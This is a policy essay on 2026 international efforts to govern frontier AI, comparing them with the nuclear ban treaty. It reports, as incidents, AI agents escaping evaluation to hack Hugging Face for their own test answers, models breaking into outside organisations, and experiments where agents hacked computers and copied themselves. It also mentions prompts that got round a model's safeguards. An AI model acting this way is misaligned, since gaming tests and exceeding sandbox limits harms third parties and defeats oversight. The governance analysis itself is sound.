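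The United States objects mainly to international bodies, and less to cooperation as such. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said that Washington was still talking to allies about coordinated responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Washington is therefore willing to negotiate protection from some kinds of harm, at least with its allies, but not an institution in which 193 states help to set thresholds for American companies.

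China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity, cooperation and equal weight for development and safety. China had also welcomed the UN's new bodies on AI. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) described the resolution that created them as a significant step forward. China's position sounds much friendlier to non-developer states than the American one, but it has required little of China so far because the UN bodies have no power over Chinese companies. China also did not sign the one text whose signatories asked for an institution with thresholds and verification.

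Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to set its own controls and any international dialogue to run by consensus. The forums that supporters of the nuclear ban left also ran by consensus.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Two days after the Council meeting, as President Xi ended a three-day visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a bilateral agreement to open a communication channel for AI incidents and hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. The visit produced no major breakthroughs, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026).

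The United States and China could not agree on a name for their talks on AI. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because President Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese government called them the AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are otherwise almost identical. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides were due to meet by November.

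The channel could be useful in a crisis. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, Washington could tell Beijing what had happened before Beijing treated it as an attack. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a similar reason on 10 November, saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen later that month to advance the dialogue.

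The 20 countries had asked for testing and incident reports too, so everyone would benefit if the two developer states got better at them. But in announcing the channel, the two governments mentioned only each other. If another agent entered an Australian database, the arrangement would not oblige the United States to tell Australia. It also sets no limit on what either country may build, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Other states may gain some protection from the arrangement, but they have no formal role in it.

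### Paris and Bridgetown

On 9 November 2026, governments, researchers and some of the biggest AI companies endorsed a declaration in Paris. They pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Finland endorsed the declaration, and Stubb joined the meeting by video.

Both pledges match requests that Stubb and Støre had made seven weeks earlier, so the Paris declaration is the closest thing to a positive response. The companies' participation is also progress, since they would do the testing. But a pledge lets each company decide how thoroughly to test and what to do about a worrying result. The companies had already promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk, so a company delaying a release because of what outside evaluators found would be a better sign of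 change.

On 23 November, Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. The prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted each country to be free to develop, test and use AI as it chose, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, to give each country at least basic computing power.

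The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, lenders and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Despite its title, the document is largely a request for access. The organisers could reasonably argue that access is part of safety, because a country without computers or engineers cannot test a foreign model or respond when one fails.

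At the close of the summit, Guterres called on UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He wanted it to be "globally inclusive", in the words of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. His proposal is broader than the Global Call's, because it covers evaluation and oversight as well as limits, but it is no more binding. A secretary-general cannot compel governments to negotiate, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press them to meet the deadline.

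### The panel and the Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating two bodies in which non-developer states have seats, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews evidence and is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and others. Its agenda covers safe AI, gaps in developing countries' capacity, the social and economic effects of AI, and how national rules can work together, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

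The agreement of August 2025 did not last. In February 2026, 117 states, including China and many American allies, voted in the Assembly to appoint the panel's 40 members. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Assembly decides by majority, so the American objection could not stop the panel. The vote is a poor measure of how much the 117 states want limits on AI, because appointing scientists does not commit a government to anything.

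The panel has already published a brief on the risks of AI agents, which covers the OpenAI agents' escape in July. Governments without their own AI laboratories therefore have an account of the incident that does not come from the company responsible. The organisers of the Global Call had hoped for a brief on which red lines scientists consider clear and verifiable, which would have been more directly useful to them.

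The Dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. Neither country has a frontier AI company. The Global Call's organisers had suggested that the meeting define red lines. Non-developer states can put thresholds on the agenda there, but no developer has to accept the outcome.

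### Which demands come first

| Text or meeting | A say over thresholds | Access | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Governments should agree on shared thresholds | No request | Main subject |
| Norwegian and Finnish call, September 2026 | An institution that can convene states | Expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Main subject, through testing and incident reports |
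| Paris declaration, November 2026 | None reported | None reported | Main subject, through testing and warnings |
| Bridgetown summit, November 2026 | Guterres's inclusive framework | Main subject, through investment and shared computing | Human control of frontier models |
| UN Global Dialogue, from 2025 | A yearly forum without binding powers | Capacity gaps in developing countries | Safe development |

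Protection is the most common demand, and the easiest for developer states to accept because they can provide it without sharing control. The United States and China have already begun to discuss testing and incidents. The demand made least forcefully in these texts is for a say over thresholds. Its strongest form is a proposal to "explore" an institution that could call a meeting. The governments behind it did not ask for a vote on whether a company may release a model. They may have kept the request modest to avoid alienating Washington, or because they did not yet agree on what a threshold should be.

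Access is most prominent at Bridgetown, the meeting most concerned with the Global South. Mottley wanted countries to be able to build and use AI, while the Norwegian and Finnish call asks for a different kind of access, to evaluators and expertise. This second kind is closely tied to standing. If an institution convened its members because a model had crossed a threshold, a government with no evaluators of its own and no outside ones it trusted would have to take the developer's word for how dangerous the model was.

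Wider access could also work against protection, because more people would be able to misuse powerful models. The conflict is small at present. A regional pool of processors that gives each country basic computing power would be far too small to train a frontier model, though it could run and test existing ones. The conflict would become harder to avoid if governments asked for the most capable models, because those are the models any threshold would be meant to restrict.

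## What the nuclear record predicts for AI red lines

On 4 December 2026, the last day of their review conference, the ban treaty's members called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned of the risks of building AI into nuclear command systems (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026). No nuclear-armed state attended. States that want limits on frontier AI but don't develop it could end up in the same position, with a large majority and an agreed text but no developer state present.

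How likely that is depends on how much the nuclear case can tell us about AI. An analogy is more useful if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong, and if we can say how each difference between the two cases would change the result, than if it only makes a danger vivid. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the first years after the discovery of fission, deterrence and arms races, institutions such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and safety rules for nuclear power. The review does not discuss the ban treaty, which suggests that this literature has paid little attention to what states without nuclear weapons tried to do about them.

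### Four predictions

| Prediction | Basis in the nuclear record | Sign to watch for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-developer states can set the agenda and win a majority | 113 votes to open negotiations, 122 for the treaty | A General Assembly vote to negotiate a red line on frontier AI | No such proposal by the end of 2028, or one that fewer than half of UN members support |
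| Leading developer states stay away, or object to "global governance" | All nine possessors missed the negotiations and every later meeting | An American request that allies vote no, or Chinese absence from talks without a veto | The United States or China negotiating where neither can block the result |
| States that depend on them sign general appeals but balk at binding text | 159 states joined a statement about harm, and 86 had endorsed the pledge to seek a ban three weeks later | The 20 countries behind the Norwegian and Finnish call split when they have to vote on binding limits | Most of the 20 vote yes |
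| A treaty without developers changes wording before conduct | Draft NPT texts mention the ban, while arsenals have not shrunk because of it | Governments and companies adopt the treaty's terms and release models as before | A company withholds a model because it crosses the treaty's line |

The first prediction is the safest, because smaller states also won majorities for the bans on mines and cluster munitions, and 117 states appointed the UN's AI panel in February 2026 over American opposition. But none of the AI votes so far has required states to do much, and support for the nuclear ban fell as the texts came closer to requiring action.

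The second prediction has partly come true, since the White House told the Security Council in both 2025 and 2026 that it rejects global governance of AI. This does not support the nuclear comparison, because the rejection had already happened when the prediction was made. China is harder to predict than the United States. Rust (2025), in *Neither Global Development nor Nuclear Disarmament Happen Unilaterally*, records that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the UN study of nuclear war, but it kept enlarging its arsenal. China might likewise support studies of AI, and perhaps even talks, as long as they did not bind Chinese companies.

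The third prediction rests almost entirely on the nuclear case. Most of NATO joined the bans on mines and cluster munitions, and those bans left the alliance intact. So we should expect dependent states to resist a binding text only if it threatens something they get from a developer state.

The fourth depends on what the red line prohibits. States had substitutes for mines and nerve gas, so they gave them up more readily than nuclear weapons. A state developing AI would give up little by accepting a rule that AI may never decide to launch a nuclear weapon, so that rule might affect conduct quickly. It would give up far more by accepting a limit on how capable a model may become.

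### The case against nuclear comparisons

Some writers reject the whole comparison. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. First, the most important political use of nuclear technology is a weapon, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Second, a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few people can get, and AI has no equivalent ingredient. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly brought large numbers into China despite export controls, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Third, even one old bomb transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. The article recommends building on standards bodies and sector regulators, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and argues that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes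 time away from more practical work. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) reached a similar conclusion.

These are good objections to copying the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, which work by controlling materials. They apply less well to the ban treaty. Its supporters controlled no uranium and relied on votes and stigma, so AI's lack of a scarce ingredient hardly matters to that comparison. AI's wide range of uses matters a lot, because campaigners cannot stigmatise a technology that hospitals and schools use every day. They would have to single out particular uses or behaviours. AI's value also rises gradually, so there is no natural place to draw a line, but the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was not natural either, as Tannenwald argues.

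In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) thinks that the stigma against nuclear weapons offers a useful lesson for dealing with dangerous AI practices. But many AI systems are easy to copy once built, so stigma alone would be hard to maintain, and governments might also have to require licences and track the chips that developers use for training.

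Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry and reminds people that governments once took very radical proposals seriously. Even a policy that worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI can be instructive, on this view. This is a fair defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but it does not make the four predictions more reliable. Judging their reliability requires weighing the differences between nuclear weapons and AI one by one.

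### Where non-developer states have an advantage

AI companies want customers in countries such as Brazil and India, whereas warhead makers do not need them. A country with a large market can therefore make safety testing a condition of sale, regardless of what the United States or China has signed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already lists loss of control among four risks that require assessment. Market access may be the most important difference in favour of non-developer states, because the mine ban's clearest effect on those outside the treaty also came through lost customers. A small country has much less leverage, since a company can leave its market. Rules about sales may also fail to cover what happens inside a laboratory before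 a model goes on sale.

That gap matters because some of the worst incidents so far happened during testing. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe how the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet and broken into outside organisations. Governments worried about AI can name organisations that an AI system broke into this year, which should help them set the agenda, whereas governments at Oslo in 2013 had to argue from simulations and decades-old events.

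AI harm that crosses borders may not help the affected countries set limits. Nuclear tests also harmed people in other countries, and the states that carried them out kept their weapons. Lederer reports that Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, credits the 2026 review conference with the wider French compensation law and a British inquiry into nuclear test veterans. The timing is weak evidence that the conference led to either. If AI developers behave like these states, they will offer incident reports and compensation well before they accept a limit on what they build.

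Non-developers also face a less established opposing argument than supporters of the nuclear ban did. By 2017 the nuclear-armed states had spent decades refining the argument that their weapons keep the peace, while nobody has an equally settled argument that unrestricted AI development does. The usual argument for racing is that a great power will lose its status if it falls behind. According to the Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?*, some developers have also supported ways to slow down. Anthropic called in 2026 for the option to slow or pause frontier development, and days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki proposed an international body that could slow it when needed. Both companies have continued to release new models, so these statements show that they are open to a limit, but not that they are holding back.

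This advantage may not last. In 1946 the United States offered, in the Baruch Plan, to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. Hatz describes how support for such ideas declined as the Cold War set in, and how historians of the period treat 1944 to 1951 as a brief opening. A deterrence doctrine for AI may already be forming. Several American authors have proposed one in which rival powers would threaten to sabotage any attempt to gain dominance through AI. If governments adopted it, they could justify their AI programmes much as they justify their warheads.

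### Where they have a harder task

A threshold for AI can go out of date within months, whereas an inspector could recognise a warhead from 1960 or from 2026 by much the same features. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement that caps the computing power used to train a model, and notes that models would keep improving under the cap because of better data and algorithms. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would decide on the conditions for relaxing the limits. Members could leave at four months' notice, compared with twelve under the ban treaty. Four months is about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken. A treaty that needs this much updating also needs a permanent staff of experts, but most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers.

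Methods for verifying compliance with AI red lines are immature. A majority of states could still adopt a treaty, as the nuclear ban showed, but developer states would have a respectable reason to stay out. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to a loss of control, and found none that gave strong grounds for expecting the same results outside the laboratory. But one author in Hatz's review argues that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips, and Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that independent auditors could check limits on frontier development.

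Finally, non-developers want to use the models that developers make, so the closest parallel is nuclear energy rather than warheads. A coalition for AI red lines would probably ask for guaranteed access to models and resist checks on its own use of them, as the ban's supporters did when bargaining over reactors and inspections.

### Is access to a model like a nuclear umbrella?

Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* explains that allies under the nuclear umbrella received American or Soviet protection in return for giving up their own nuclear ambitions. Nearly all umbrella states later stayed out of the ban negotiations. If using American AI makes governments similarly dependent, they will avoid any binding limit that the United States opposes.

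The best evidence on this comes from June 2026, when Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share the same underlying system, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Three days after the release, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

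The government worried that attackers could get around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify flaws in software. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that other public models could find the same flaws. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be transparent and set out in law.

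Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to important new models, prompt warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. It announced no matching promises to other governments.

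This closely resembled a nuclear umbrella in that the protector decided alone. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point out that Anthropic had opened its cyber defence programme to European organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, only ten days before the order. The order made no exception for them.

The dependence was weaker in other respects. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, and the company found that several rival systems, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws in Amazon's report. No ally could replace American warheads so easily. Users of American AI also haven't promised not to build their own. Germany and Japan would have to break or leave the NPT to build a bomb, but they are free to build a frontier model if they can afford it. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) warns that sweeping restrictions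 could lose Washington its allies' trust and push them to develop alternatives.

The order could therefore make some dependent states more cautious, because they have seen how quickly they can lose access. Others might conclude that loyalty gains them nothing, and so feel freer to support limits that the United States dislikes. Several umbrella states signed the Norwegian and Finnish call three months later, but it was not binding, so their signatures don't show which reaction is stronger. The June order also did not link access to how a government votes at the UN. A leaked American paper that made this link, like the one sent to NATO allies in 2016, would be strong evidence that access works like the nuclear umbrella. Without such evidence, it seems reasonable to expect dependent states to hesitate more over AI red lines than over landmines, but less than over nuclear weapons.

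Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized countries to escape this dependence by building frontier models together. They admit that Europe has only about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and that nobody has yet used the newest methods of training across distant data centres at the scale of the largest models. Success would also turn the partner countries into developers with an expensive product to protect, which might make them less keen on red lines.

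The episode also offers supporters of red lines some encouragement, because it showed that a developer state can take a model away from its users almost at once, whereas dismantling an arsenal takes years. But the order only limited who could use the models and did not stop anyone from building a more capable one.

### A red line on AI that copies itself

A group of non-developer states could seek to forbid AI systems from copying themselves without permission by following the humanitarian initiative's path from evidence to a conference, a pledge, a mandate and a treaty text. They could start from the definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which describes an AI agent that, without human supervision, sets up a complete working replica of itself on other machines.

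States that wanted AI red lines would have enough evidence to begin. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed AI agents to break into other computers and install a working copy of a model there. Some succeeded, and some of the copies went on to make further copies. One Anthropic model rarely succeeded, but another released nine months later usually did. The agents were following instructions and the researchers had left the target computers poorly defended, so the experiment shows that models can copy themselves under easy conditions, not that they tend to spread unprompted.

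Other assessments are more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that current systems did not consistently show abilities of this kind in deployment. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), citing work from 2025, states that agents cannot yet replicate fully on their own with publicly available techniques. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed point in opposite directions. However, their review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which predate the models that did best in the experiment by Air and colleagues, so some of the disagreement comes from assessing systems of different dates. Delegates at Oslo had to accept much larger uncertainties about soot and famine than these assessments leave about replication.

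A conference would be easy to arrange. Norway, Barbados and others have recently brought governments together to discuss AI, and Geneva is due to host an AI summit in 2027. Researchers could even repeat the experiment on isolated machines in front of the delegates. The companies might well attend, unlike the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which boycotted the Oslo conference.

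The pledge should also attract wide support, since few governments would publicly defend AI that spreads without permission. But Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed their own rules on autonomous replication while AI was getting better at it. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy originally treated the ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI has moved it to a category that no longer holds up releases. The companies may believe that other thresholds cover the danger better, but a pledge would still mean restoring a limit they chose to remove.

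Next, supporters would need a mandate to negotiate. In a forum that works by consensus, the proposal would probably fail at this stage, as the proposal on autonomous weapons did in November 2026. In the General Assembly, it could pass by a large majority. The United States would probably vote no, China might abstain or vote yes, and US allies that had signed the pledge would have to decide whether to vote with the United States.

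Negotiations over the red line would most likely stall on its wording, because "without permission" doesn't specify whose permission counts. For example, a company may tell an agent to keep a website running, and the agent may respond to heavy traffic by starting more copies of itself. The owner might welcome this, or might never have imagined that the instruction allowed it. Negotiators could probably settle such cases with enough examples.

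They would find it harder to choose between banning the behaviour and banning the ability. A ban on the behaviour is easy to accept, but it is broken only after a copy has escaped. A ban on the ability would apply earlier, but it would cover models that people already use, including some whose weights have been released for download and cannot be recalled. The ability also comes from general skill in programming and managing computers, which customers pay for, so a developer could train a model to refuse but could not easily remove the skill without losing the product.

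The treaty would then need a test for whether a model crosses a red line. Suppose that a model copies itself without permission in one out of every hundred situations of a certain kind, and that an evaluator tries fifty of them. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no copying is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, so the model would probably pass. The evaluator would need 299 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. In ordinary use, such situations might arise thousands of times a day. Negotiators would have to agree on the situations, the number of trials and the failure rate they could tolerate, and then revise all three as models changed. Outside evaluators would also need access to models before their release, which only the developers or their governments can grant.

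A majority could avoid the problem by adopting a one-sentence prohibition and leaving the test for later, as the ban treaty's members did when they put off designating the authority that would verify disarmament. The majority would then have a treaty and perhaps a growing stigma, but no way to show that a particular model had crossed the line.

### Who has to be in the room

This is why many writers insist that developers must take part. Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes a new initiative whose organisers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together. Hatz cites a RAND study that contrasts the Baruch Plan with the NPT. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT succeeded once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop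 the bomb from spreading. The study predicts no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the Asterisk essay that Bunk excerpts, also describes a tacit American and Soviet partnership behind the NPT.

The history supports them on conduct, since every large change in the holders' behaviour described so far came with either their cooperation or a ready substitute. But the NPT shows that securing their cooperation can mean accepting an unequal bargain. An AI treaty written mainly by the United States and China might similarly restrict newcomers more than the two leaders.

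Acting early may reduce that burden, because governments accept a limit more easily before anyone relies on what it forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would forbid all its parties to develop superintelligence. According to its commentary, the NPT contained a threat that already existed, while this agreement would prevent one. The commentary cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a precedent.

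Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have already joined the hypothetical agreement, but getting them to join would be the hardest part for countries that don't develop AI. In Finke's pessimistic case, members cannot stop one another from breaking the limits, and they comply mainly because breaking them would damage their reputation. That damage depends partly on how other countries react, so countries that buy AI without building it still have a role. Rust argues that states outside the great powers have leverage as a bloc because Washington and Beijing compete for influence over them, but accepts that they cannot bring about disarmament alone.

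Companies complicate the choice, because they could take part even if their governments refused. OpenAI or Anthropic could give an international body the early access to models it would need to test for self-copying. But the order of June 2026 covered every foreign national, wherever they were, and under a similar order the body's foreign evaluators would immediately lose that access.
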